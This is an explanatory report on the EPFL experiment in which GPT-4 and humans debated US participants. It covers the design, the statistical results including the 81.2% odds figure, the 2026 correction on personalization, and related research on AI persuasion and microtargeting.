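# The EPFL Debate Experiment on Whether GPT-4 Persuades Better Than People

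## What did the EPFL team test, and how did the experiment work?

Between December 2023 and April 2024, a team based mainly at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, had 900 people in the United States debate a political or social question in writing. Each debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents could see basic facts about the person they were debating. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 with those facts moved people's stated opinions more than human debaters did. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they withdrew a further claim, that the experiment had shown GPT-4 to be more persuasive with the facts than without them.

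### Persuasion by language models before the experiment

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Personalization, usually called microtargeting in campaigns and advertising, means fitting an argument to facts about the person it addresses. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election.

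Whether microtargeting works is less clear than its reputation suggests. Tailoring can only help if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reviews a good deal of research suggesting that a persuasive political message moves most groups in much the same way. Microtargeting was also expensive, since somebody had to profile the audience and write a separate message for each type of person. An LLM can write those messages for almost nothing, which made it more urgent to find out whether tailoring works.

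By early 2024, researchers had good evidence that LLMs could write persuasive text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) reports three experiments conducted with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two earlier OpenAI models, shifted readers' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments also tested messages written by ordinary people, which were about as persuasive.

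Two studies of personalization reached different results. Hackenburg and Margetts put people's answers about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's prompts. The tailored messages raised support for a position by 4.8 percentage points on average, and GPT-4's untailored message raised it by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT to suit the reader's personality were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

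Participants in these studies read a fixed text and then answered questions about it, so they could not object and get a reply. Noam Slonim and colleagues described an autonomous debating system in 2021 that performed well in competitive debates but fell short against human experts. Very little work had compared an LLM with ordinary people in live conversation. The EPFL team thought live conversation was the more important setting because companies train products such as ChatGPT for it. Robert West, who heads the EPFL laboratory where the study began, also wanted to know how much a model gains from knowing who it is talking to. In EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, he described the six facts in the study as a limited proxy for what a model could learn about someone from social media.

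### The course of a debate

Participants used a website that the team had built on Empirica, a toolkit for online experiments in which people interact in real time. They first completed a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to a condition and matched each of them with an opponent. It also randomly chose a debate proposition for each pair and who would argue for it (PRO) and who against it (CON).

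Each debate was about one of 30 propositions, such as "Should the Penny Stay in Circulation?" Participants first had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and report how much they had thought about it before. They did this before learning which side they would argue. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument without seeing their opponent's, three minutes to write a rebuttal, and three to write a conclusion, in which they could respond to the opponent's rebuttal or return to their first points. The format is a simplified version of competitive academic debate.

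After the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and only then did the site reveal the answer. The team had told them that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible and that identifying an AI was not part of the task. The median participant finished the experiment in 16 minutes and earned US$3.15.

### Twelve conditions, 900 people and 750 data points

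Salvi and colleagues varied three things: whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw the participant's six survey answers, and whether the proposition came from a group of topics on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. This gave 12 conditions, and the team ran 50 debates in each, five on every topic in the group. Across all topics, each of the four kinds of opponent had 150 debates.

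| Opponent | Debates | Participants | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data (human baseline) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human with personal data | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

There are more people than debates because each debate between humans had two participants. The drop from 900 people to 750 data points comes entirely from the second row, where one person could see the other's survey answers. The team analysed opinion change only in the person whose answers were visible, since that person was in the same position as someone debating GPT-4 when it had their personal data.

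In the human baseline, neither person had personal data about the other, so both were in the same position and the team counted both. The published effects compare each of the other three conditions with this baseline. The team adjusted its margins of error because two people who debated each other are not independent observations.

### GPT-4's instructions

The preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reproduces the prompts, which are simple. GPT-4 had to pretend to be in an online debate on the proposition and argue the side it had drawn. It had to write one or two sentences per turn, skip rhetorical greetings, and avoid addressing the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The rebuttal prompt included the participant's opening, and the conclusion prompt included the participant's rebuttal. Human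 debaters wrote longer texts than GPT-4, at least partly because of its two-sentence limit.

In the condition with personal data, the prompt also listed the participant's gender, age, race, education, employment status and political orientation, with the last marked "important". The team told GPT-4 to use this list "astutely" to craft arguments more likely to convince this opponent, but never to mention the traits or reveal that it knew them. They gave it no examples of good tailoring and no advice on which arguments suit which people. Human debaters in the matching condition saw the same six answers and had to absorb them while being timed.

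The experiment used gpt-4-0613, a version of the model from June 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as its shutdown date, so anyone who repeats the experiment now will probably have to use a different model.

### How the team chose and sorted the topics

The team started with 60 candidate propositions from sources such as ProCon.org, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and practice topics for school debaters. Each proposition had to be easy to understand, broad, and divisive enough to debate, and people had to be able to think of reasons on both sides without doing research. The team rejected "Should the US Senate Keep the Filibuster?" as too technical, and it rejected a question on whether humans are the main cause of climate change because arguing it well takes data.

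In November 2023 the team had 60 US residents rate the candidate propositions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 20 people rating each one. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the proposition, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. The team dropped the 10 propositions on which opinion was most one-sided and then the 20 that the raters thought hardest to debate, which left 30.

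To sort these, the team computed the strength of opinion on each topic as the average distance of the ratings from the neutral answer:

strength = average of |3 − rating|

If all 20 raters answer 3, the strength is 0. If ten answer 1 and ten answer 5, the strength is 2, the maximum. The ten topics with the lowest strength, including keeping the penny, formed the low-strength group. The next ten, including using animals in scientific research, formed the medium group, and the last ten, including considering race in college admissions, formed the high group.

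Some of the placements are odd. Legal abortion and the death penalty are in the low-strength group, while school uniforms are in the high-strength group. Only twenty people rated each topic, and Salvi and colleagues noted in the preprint that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt. The study's findings about "high-strength topics" are therefore about ten particular propositions, and are weak evidence of what happens when people hold an opinion firmly.

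### Agreement with the opponent's side

The raw ratings cannot be compared directly, because a move up the scale means opposite things for the two sides. A PRO debater who comes to agree less with the proposition has moved toward the opponent; a CON debater who does the same has moved away. The team therefore reversed the scale for everyone on the PRO side:

- for a participant assigned PRO, agreement with the opponent's side = 6 − rating
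- for a participant assigned CON, agreement with the opponent's side = rating

If a participant assigned to argue for keeping the penny gives a rating of 4 before the debate and 3 after it, the reversed score rises from 2 to 3, one point toward the opponent. If the rating instead rises from 4 to 5, the reversed score falls from 2 to 1. This kind of shift, toward the side the participant argued, is called hardening in the rest of this account. CON debaters' ratings are not reversed, so a change from 2 to 3 is already a move toward the opponent.

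The reversal assumes, as the team acknowledges, that 3 is a true midpoint, so someone who rates a proposition at 4 would rate its negation at 2. That seems reasonable for questions of this kind. Because the team assigned sides at random, many participants had to argue for something they did not believe. A person who rated the penny proposition at 2 but drew the PRO side began the debate at 4 on the reversed scale, close to the opponent's position and with only one point left to move toward it. The statistical model therefore adjusts for the first rating when comparing second ratings across conditions.

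### Recruitment, exclusions and changes to the plan

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to be at least 18, and they had to be in the United States because most of the topics concern American public life. Each could debate only once. The sample was almost evenly split between men and women. It was fairly young, with a third of the participants between 25 and 34 and fewer than 5% aged 65 or older.

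Human participants might have used an AI themselves, which would have undermined the comparison, so the team banned such tools and read through every debate. It discarded 20 debates in which at least one participant showed clear signs of AI use or plagiarism, such as an impossible typing speed or text in ChatGPT's recognizable style. It discarded another 13 because someone had submitted empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers. The team then recruited replacements, so the 900 participants include nobody from the discarded debates. The people who made these judgments knew which condition each debate belonged to, which is not ideal, but they removed only 33 debates and 600 remained.

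The team had preregistered the study on 18 December 2023, filing a public, dated plan before collecting the data. The plan had nine conditions in a 3 × 3 design, which crossed three kinds of opponent (a human, GPT-4 without personal data, and GPT-4 with personal data) with the three groups of topics. Human debaters with personal data were only a possible addition, on a sample of topics, if resources allowed. The team ultimately ran this fourth kind of opponent on all 30 topics, with the same number of debates as the others, and described the full design as 2 × 2 × 3. The team disclosed the change in the article and reported the original 3 × 3 analysis in the supplement, with consistent results. The change gives little reason for suspicion, since it added a comparison already mentioned in the plan and removed nothing.

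Accounts of the study give two sample sizes, 820 and 900, because the team finished some debates after releasing the preprint. When the preprint appeared in March 2024, the team had completed 150 debates with each of the other three kinds of opponent but only 110 of the 150 between humans in which one side had personal data. Those debates involved 820 people, the figure in EPFL's own announcement and in any account that relies on the preprint. The remaining 40 debates added 80 participants, so the article, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published online on 19 May 2025, reports 900. The comparison between GPT-4 with personal data and the human baseline uses the same number of debates in both versions.

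## What did the debates show, and what do the headline numbers mean?

Only GPT-4 with personal data did measurably better than the human baseline. Salvi and colleagues report that people who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side. An 81.2% increase in odds is not the same as an 81.2% increase in the number of people who changed their minds.

### From odds to people

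The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40% of people in the human baseline finished above some point on the scale of agreement with the opponent's side, the odds would be 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% means multiplying them by 1.812 (the odds ratio), which gives about 1.21. As a percentage, that is 1.21 divided by 2.21, or about 55%, so 15 more people in every hundred would finish above that point. The gain is smaller when the starting share is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a baseline of 10% would rise only to about 17%.

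The table applies the same arithmetic to all three comparisons.

| Opponent | Change in odds against the human baseline | 95% confidence interval | P value | What a baseline share of 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 | 55% (46% to 63%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | 45% (36% to 54%) |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | 36% (28% to 45%) |

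A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, built by a method that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the opponents were equally persuasive. The team called a result statistically significant when its P value was below 0.05, and only the result in the first row met that threshold.

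The experiment was too small to give precise estimates for the other two rows of the table. The article describes GPT-4 without personal data as "on par with" human opponents, but the interval runs from somewhat worse than humans to almost as good as the estimate for GPT-4 with personal data. Humans who saw their opponent's survey answers may have done a little better than the baseline or a good deal worse. The table also doesn't show whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, even though one GPT-4 row is significant and the other is not. Testing this requires comparing the two directly, and Salvi and colleagues reported in their correction that the difference was not significant.

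### The model behind the odds

The simplest way to analyse the ratings would be to average them, but that treats the five answers as evenly spaced. The step from 3 to 4 might be a small change of mind and the step from 4 to 5 a large one. The team therefore used a partial proportional odds model, which needs only the order of the answers. It cuts the scale in four places and considers, at each cut, the odds of finishing above it:

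odds at cut a = P(second rating > a) ÷ P(second rating ≤ a), for a = 1, 2, 3 and 4

Here "rating" means agreement with the opponent's side. The model estimates one odds ratio for each kind of opponent, and that ratio applies at all four cuts between the five possible ratings. Because of this "proportional odds" assumption, a single figure of 81.2% can describe answers on a five-point scale.

Salvi and colleagues tested the assumption because it can fail. In the preprint, they found no significant violation for any of the three kinds of opponent, though humans with personal data came close (P = 0.06). The assumption clearly failed for the participants' first ratings. This is unsurprising, because starting at 5 rather than 4 raises the chance of finishing above 4 much more than the chance of finishing above 1. The model therefore lets the influence of the first rating differ from cut to cut,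 which makes it "partial".

### What the 64.4% figure means

According to the article's abstract, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the main result in another form, calculated from the odds ratio as 1.812 ÷ 2.812.

To see why, suppose that among people with the same first rating, 54.7% of those who debated GPT-4 with personal data and 40% of those in the human baseline finish above a certain point on the scale. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person who debated GPT-4 is above that point and the other is below it in 32.8% of pairs (0.547 × 0.60). The reverse happens in 18.1% (0.453 × 0.40). In the remaining 49.1%, both people are on the same side of the point, which counts as a tie. Excluding ties, the person who debated GPT-4 finishes higher in 64.4% of pairs.

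This conversion is exact for an outcome with two values. With five ordered answers it is an approximation, and slightly too high here. Suppose that 15% of the baseline group finish at 1, 24% at 2, 36% at 3, 17% at 4 and 8% at 5, which is close to what the model in the preprint implies for a typical participant. With an odds ratio of 1.812, the person who debated GPT-4 then finishes higher in about 47% of pairs and lower in 29%, with 24% tied. Leaving out the ties gives 62%, which is close enough to 64.4%. The ties matter more, because "64% of the time" sounds like a share of all pairs, and that share is about 47%.

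The figure is not a share of debates won, either. Nobody judged the debates, and the two people in each imaginary pair never met. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* misreports the result as GPT-4 being "64% more persuasive" than humans, which is a different and larger claim. The publisher's press release, on the same page, has the correct "64% of the time" but does not mention ties.

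### Much of the gap is hardening that did not occur

An odds ratio compares two groups but doesn't show which way either group moved. In the preprint, people in the human baseline moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved an average of 0.14 points toward it, a difference of 0.36 points on the five-point scale. The article's linear regression, which the team offers as a more intuitive but less suitable analysis, gives the same difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.60.

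About three-fifths of that gap therefore comes from people hardening their positions against human opponents, which did not happen with GPT-4. The average movement toward GPT-4's side was 0.14 points, small enough that the true effect could be zero. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 150 people is roughly −0.05 to +0.33. The experiment gives good evidence that people who debated GPT-4 finished closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 moved people toward its side at all.

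The other two kinds of opponent also left people further from the opponent's position on average. The article calls this a backfire reaction, which is slightly misleading because the term usually describes someone who clings to a belief when challenged. In this experiment, the software assigned sides at random, so someone who liked the penny, had to argue against it and ended up liking it less would count as a backfire, even though they had changed their mind.

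Salvi and colleagues suggest in the preprint that part of the hardening was self-persuasion. Participants wrote their openings before reading anything from their opponent, and they may have convinced themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because nobody wrote arguments without an opponent or read an opponent's arguments without writing their own. Self-persuasion also cannot explain the gap by itself. Everyone wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so it should have had the same effect in every condition, unless people put less effort into arguing with GPT-4.

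### Did strong opinions resist?

When the team analysed each group of topics separately, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was significant for the low- and medium-strength topics but not for the high-strength ones (+64.2%, P = 0.14). This does not show that people with strong opinions were harder to persuade, because the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect was smaller on the high-strength topics than on the others. The confidence interval for the high-strength topics runs from −14.7% to +216.1%, which includes both no effect and an effect more than twice as large as the overall one. Each group of topics had only 50 people who debated GPT-4 with personal data.

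In the preregistered analysis, however, which leaves out human debaters who had personal data, the effect was significant in all three groups. A result whose significance depends on a slight change in the analysis is weak evidence. The groups also poorly reflected how strongly the debaters felt.

The preprint contains a better test, which uses each participant's own first rating and looks at whether it changed at all, in either direction. People who started at 2 or 4 had 73.3% higher odds of changing than people who started at the neutral 3, while those who started at 1 or 5 were about as likely to change as the neutral group. Familiarity with the topic seems to have mattered more. The odds that a debater's rating changed fell by 72.9% for each extra point of knowledge that the Mechanical Turk raters had reported, on average, about the topic. But this analysis also counts people whose views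 hardened, so it doesn't show who moved toward their opponent's position.

The article's discussion states that GPT-4 outperformed humans "across every topic and demographic", which these results do not support. Each topic had five debates with each kind of opponent, far too few for a finding about any single topic. The preprint's analysis adjusts for participants' demographic traits, which helps check that the groups were comparable, but it does not test whether GPT-4's advantage differed from one demographic to another. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of moving toward their opponent, whether human or GPT-4 (P = 0.02), but this was the only significant result among 25 such coefficients, and chance alone would produce about one.

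### Human debaters who did not believe their own side

Because sides were assigned at random, some human debaters had to defend positions they disagreed with. They may have argued half-heartedly, which would have made them easier for GPT-4 to beat.

The team checked in two ways whether opponents were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned side. When they adjusted for opponents' agreement before the debate, they found no significant relationship between that agreement and persuasion (P = 0.22). In an earlier version of this check, which the preprint reports for human debates alone, opponents who believed what they were arguing did slightly worse, contrary to the objection, but the difference was not significant.

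They then repeated the main analysis using only opponents whose assigned side matched their prior opinion. GPT-4 with personal data still did better, with 122.8% higher odds (P = 0.03). This estimate is larger than the original, but its interval runs from +6.2% to +367.3%, so there is no reason to think that sincere opponents were easier to beat. The check provides some evidence that insincerity was not the whole explanation, but Salvi and colleagues say the sample is too small to settle the matter.

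A later study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with people, some of them skilled and highly incentivized, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts. Low effort by human opponents therefore probably doesn't explain AI's advantage in general, though it may have contributed to the 81.2% in the EPFL experiment.

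### Do people give way more easily to an AI?

About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. Of those who debated a human, only 52% guessed correctly, no better than chance, and the rest thought they had debated an AI.

People who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further toward that opponent's position, with 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement (95% confidence interval +3.0% to +83.3%). Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point when they think no human is on the other side. But the team points out that the causation could run the other way, since participants may have concluded that an AI wrote an argument because it was unusually good.

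To see how much this mattered, the team added participants' guesses to the model. The effect of GPT-4 with personal data fell only from +81.2% to +70.2% and remained significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the opponent are not enough to explain the result. This is probably right, but the check is weaker than it looks because participants guessed after the debate, when the arguments and any change of opinion could already have influenced their guesses. Adjusting for something the debate affected can distort the estimate in either direction.

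A cleaner test keeps the arguments the same and changes only what people believe about their source. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of such experiments, which Tomaino published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view.

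People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that people argue less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. Arguing back would have made them rehearse their own reasons, so arguing less left them more open to persuasion.

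This difference in effort could make self-persuasion weaker against GPT-4, but two features of the EPFL debates should have limited the difference. Everybody had to write a rebuttal, and the team had told everybody to be as persuasive as possible. When Tomaino explicitly asked participants to persuade their partner, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The EPFL participants also began without being told whether they were facing a person or GPT-4, and many would have had to work it out during the debate.

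Other experiments have produced different results on how much the label matters. Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, because they considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025). But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which the conversations worked whether or not people recognized the AI as an AI. Together with the small drop from 81.2% to 70.2%, these results suggest that people's beliefs about their opponent may account for some of GPT-4's advantage in the EPFL debates, but probably not most of it.

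### How GPT-4 wrote

The team analyzed the debate texts with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions and scores traits such as analytical thinking. GPT-4's texts scored much higher on analytical thinking and relied more on facts. Human debaters wrote "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. Their texts were longer and easier to read, and participants tended to think that easy-to-read texts were written by humans.

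GPT-4's instructions explain at least part of the difference in length and in the use of "you". The emphasis on facts and logic seems less tied to the prompts, since it also appeared in another comparison, reported by Stanford University. Readers who did not know who had written a set of political appeals credited the LLM's appeals with logical reasoning and clear facts, and the human ones with narrative and personal experience.

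In the EPFL debates, GPT-4 wrote less than its human counterparts and did at least as well, so it cannot have won by writing more. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a different study, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences to every two from a human persuader, and a researcher there lists its greater number of arguments among the things that made it persuasive.

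The team never varied GPT-4's analytical style, so the experiment can't show whether that style helped. Salvi and colleagues propose prompting GPT-4 to rely less on logic and more on support and trust, as the human debaters did. They think this might make it even more persuasive, in which case GPT-4 would have done well in these debates despite its style.

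## Did personal data make GPT-4 more persuasive?

Personal data may have made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the experiment did not establish this. GPT-4 with personal data differed from the human baseline both in being a model instead of a person and in having the participant's survey answers. Either difference could have produced the advantage, so testing the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

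The published odds ratios show how the two differences combine. The table sets the human baseline at 1 for the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data | Effect of adding the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.843 | × 0.843 |
| GPT-4 | 1.219 | 1.812 | × 1.487 |

Replacing the human opponent with GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 personal data multiplies them by another 1.487. Together, the two changes multiply the odds by 1.812, the headline result, which is clearly above the baseline. The estimated effect of the data is larger than that of the switch to GPT-4, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that either change has an effect by itself.

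### The correction of September 2026

Salvi and colleagues wrote in the preprint, and again in the May 2025 article, that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). On 3 September 2026, they published a correction explaining that this P value was wrong because of a calculation error. With the correct reference category (the condition the others are compared with), people who debated GPT-4 with personal data had 48.7% higher odds of greater agreement than people who debated it without (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The online article now has these numbers, but older copies still have the withdrawn P value.

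The team rewrote two passages. In the results section, they had written that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed both GPT-4 without it and humans with it. They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish from this comparison alone" that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. In the discussion, they had called the effect of personalization "particularly remarkable" given how little GPT-4 knew about each person. They now advise caution about attributing the whole advantage to personalization, since some of it may come from GPT-4's general persuasiveness, but still call "the effect" particularly remarkable.

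Salvi and colleagues maintain that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms humans. That claim is sound, because the error did not affect the comparison with the human baseline. They also maintain that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, which is less secure. Later in the original discussion, they ask why GPT-4 was "significantly more effective" with personal data than without. This sentence seems to have been overlooked, since the correction does not list it among the changes.

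The evidence is only slightly weaker than it had seemed, since P values of 0.04 and 0.07 are close. Personal data could still have a sizeable benefit. If 45% of people finish above some point on the scale after debating GPT-4 without personal data, the estimate implies that 55% would do so after debating it with personal data, with an interval from 44% to 65%.

Salvi and colleagues think the result probably reflects limited statistical power, and the experiment did have too few debates to detect a real difference reliably. A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that if the true benefit were 48.7%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference a little less than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 debates in each condition instead of 150. Low power means the team could have missed a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that there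 was one.

### Did GPT-4 use the data better than people did?

GPT-4 with personal data did much better than humans with personal data. Dividing 1.812 by 0.843 gives an odds ratio of about 2.15. But GPT-4 might have beaten those people anyway, with or without the survey answers. The claim that it used the answers more effectively is about how much each kind of opponent gained from having them, so it concerns a difference between two differences:

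effect of the data for GPT-4 ÷ effect of the data for humans = 1.487 ÷ 0.843 ≈ 1.76

Neither the article nor the correction gives a confidence interval for this ratio. Combining the published intervals as if the two effects were independent gives a range from about −0.2% to +212%, with P about 0.05. This approximate calculation was made for this report and does not appear in Salvi and colleagues' results. Assuming independence is reasonable because the effects come from four separate groups of people, but a proper test would use the team's own statistical model. Other researchers could run that test, since the team has published the debate data.

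On these numbers, the claim the team kept is only slightly better supported than the one they withdrew, yet the corrected text states it without qualification. About 30% of the gap (on a log scale, where the two effects add up) also comes from people doing worse with the survey answers than without them, and that drop could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4's advantage in using personal data could also be a product of the debate format. Human debaters who received the data had four minutes to work out what the survey answers implied and write an opening argument. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that these debaters got no extra time and that the limit may have hurt them in particular. The experiment therefore compares GPT-4's use of the data with that of people under time pressure.

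People may make better use of personal data when they are not in a timed debate. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short social media appeals for cancer charities by human writers and by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. Both tailored some appeals to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In both experiments, readers who could choose "like", "neutral" or "dislike" responded more favourably to tailored human appeals than to generic human ones. Tailoring made no significant difference to responses to GPT-4.5's appeals. It also did not significantly raise the persuasiveness ratings of the human appeals, so this is thin evidence that people tailor better than models, but it is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's apparent edge in using the data would survive if people had more time.

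### What GPT-4 might have done with the data

If the data did help, the team's measurements of GPT-4's writing style don't explain how. Its texts scored much the same with and without personal data on every feature measured, including analytical language, pronouns and length. Salvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 raised different issues with different people. In a debate about the penny, for example, it could stress the cost of minting to a conservative and the effect of rounded prices on poor households to a liberal. Both arguments could be equally analytical, so a program that counts types of words would hardly detect the difference.

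The team gives an example debate in the supplement but has not tested the idea. Researchers could test it by having readers list the arguments in each debate, without telling them whether GPT-4 had personal data, and then checking whether GPT-4's choice of arguments varied with the participants' profiles.

The prompt with personal data also told GPT-4 to use the data to persuade, so that instruction could account for part of any benefit. Giving GPT-4 the same instruction with a stranger's profile would separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction, because only the match between profile and participant would change.

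Caffier and colleagues included a condition in which readers saw appeals written for a different kind of person. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals at 4.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.93 for matched appeals and 4.94 for generic ones. GPT-4.5 evidently changed its appeals enough that the wrong profile made them less persuasive, but appeals written with the right profile were no more persuasive than generic ones.

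The results for donations were more mixed. Each participant could divide a 10-cent bonus among six charities or keep it. In the first experiment, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, tailored appeals raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a significant difference. These percentages combine human and GPT-4.5 appeals. Since the GPT-4.5 appeals were the same in both experiments, the gain in the second must have come from the new human appeals, the new participants or chance.

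### A much larger test of personalization in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides far more precise evidence. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues, 707 in total, with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

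They tried three ways of personalizing the arguments:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on conversations accompanied by the same information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant.
- They trained a second model on all this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade that participant most, and the system sent that reply.

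Averaged over methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so personalization made the models about 5% more persuasive. Estimates for individual experiments and types of model ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 points, although some of their confidence intervals reach about 2. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence had a larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

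This does not contradict the EPFL result. The interval of −2.9% to +127.6% includes very small benefits, and 150 debates per condition were too few to detect one. The models also received different information about participants. In Hackenburg and colleagues' simplest version of personalization, the model was told what the participant thought about the issue and why, but not their age or job. In the EPFL debates, GPT-4 received the participant's demographics and politics but not their initial rating.

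The length of the exchange may matter too. Conversations in the larger study averaged seven turns, and a model could learn a good deal about someone in that time without a profile. GPT-4 had only three turns of a sentence or two in the EPFL debates, so a profile might have helped more there. Nobody has tested this by varying the length of the debates. The result from Hackenburg and colleagues still deserves much more weight as a general estimate of what personalization adds to a political conversation with an AI, because it is precise and covers many models and issues.

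### Different data and different comparisons

The earlier experiments with written messages had conflicting results, perhaps partly because the researchers tailored messages to different traits and compared the tailored messages with different baselines. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored to demographics and politics, while Simchon and colleagues tailored to personality.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that tailored messages were more influential across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as an outgoing person and a reserved one. People tended to prefer the version that suited them on three of the four traits tested. This shows that they preferred an advertisement written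 for someone like them to one written for their opposite, but not that they would have preferred it to a good generic advertisement. The mismatched charity appeals suggest that a mismatch can make a message worse, in which case a matched message can win the comparison without being better than a generic one.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a very different kind of personal data in *Sensed but Not Told*. They had 24 people argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size as they talked. Before participants knew it was receiving these measurements, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across all the conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the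 measurements (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

The sample is tiny, and bodily reactions that change from minute to minute have little in common with a list of demographic facts. As in the EPFL experiment, the chatbot received extra instructions along with the data. In a preliminary check, Wei and colleagues tested the two separately and together, and asked judges whether the chatbot's replies showed signs of adapting to emotion. The judges saw such signs in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both the measurements and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. This check measured visible changes in the replies, not persuasion, but it shows how researchers could separate the effects of data and instructions.

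Researchers have tested personalization less than its prominence in discussions of AI persuasion might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study, among those it reviewed, that explicitly used personalization.

### How 81.2% became the effect of personalization

The headline result is easy to misquote as the gain from personal data. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) do this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a preprint from October. In the introduction, they write that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who has no personal data. This is the right baseline, but they credit the whole difference to personalization. When they describe their method, they omit the word "human" and compare with "a persuader operating without personalization data". In the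 discussion, they say only that personalization increases persuasiveness by "over 80%". The EPFL estimate of what personal data added to GPT-4 is 48.7%, which is not statistically significant.

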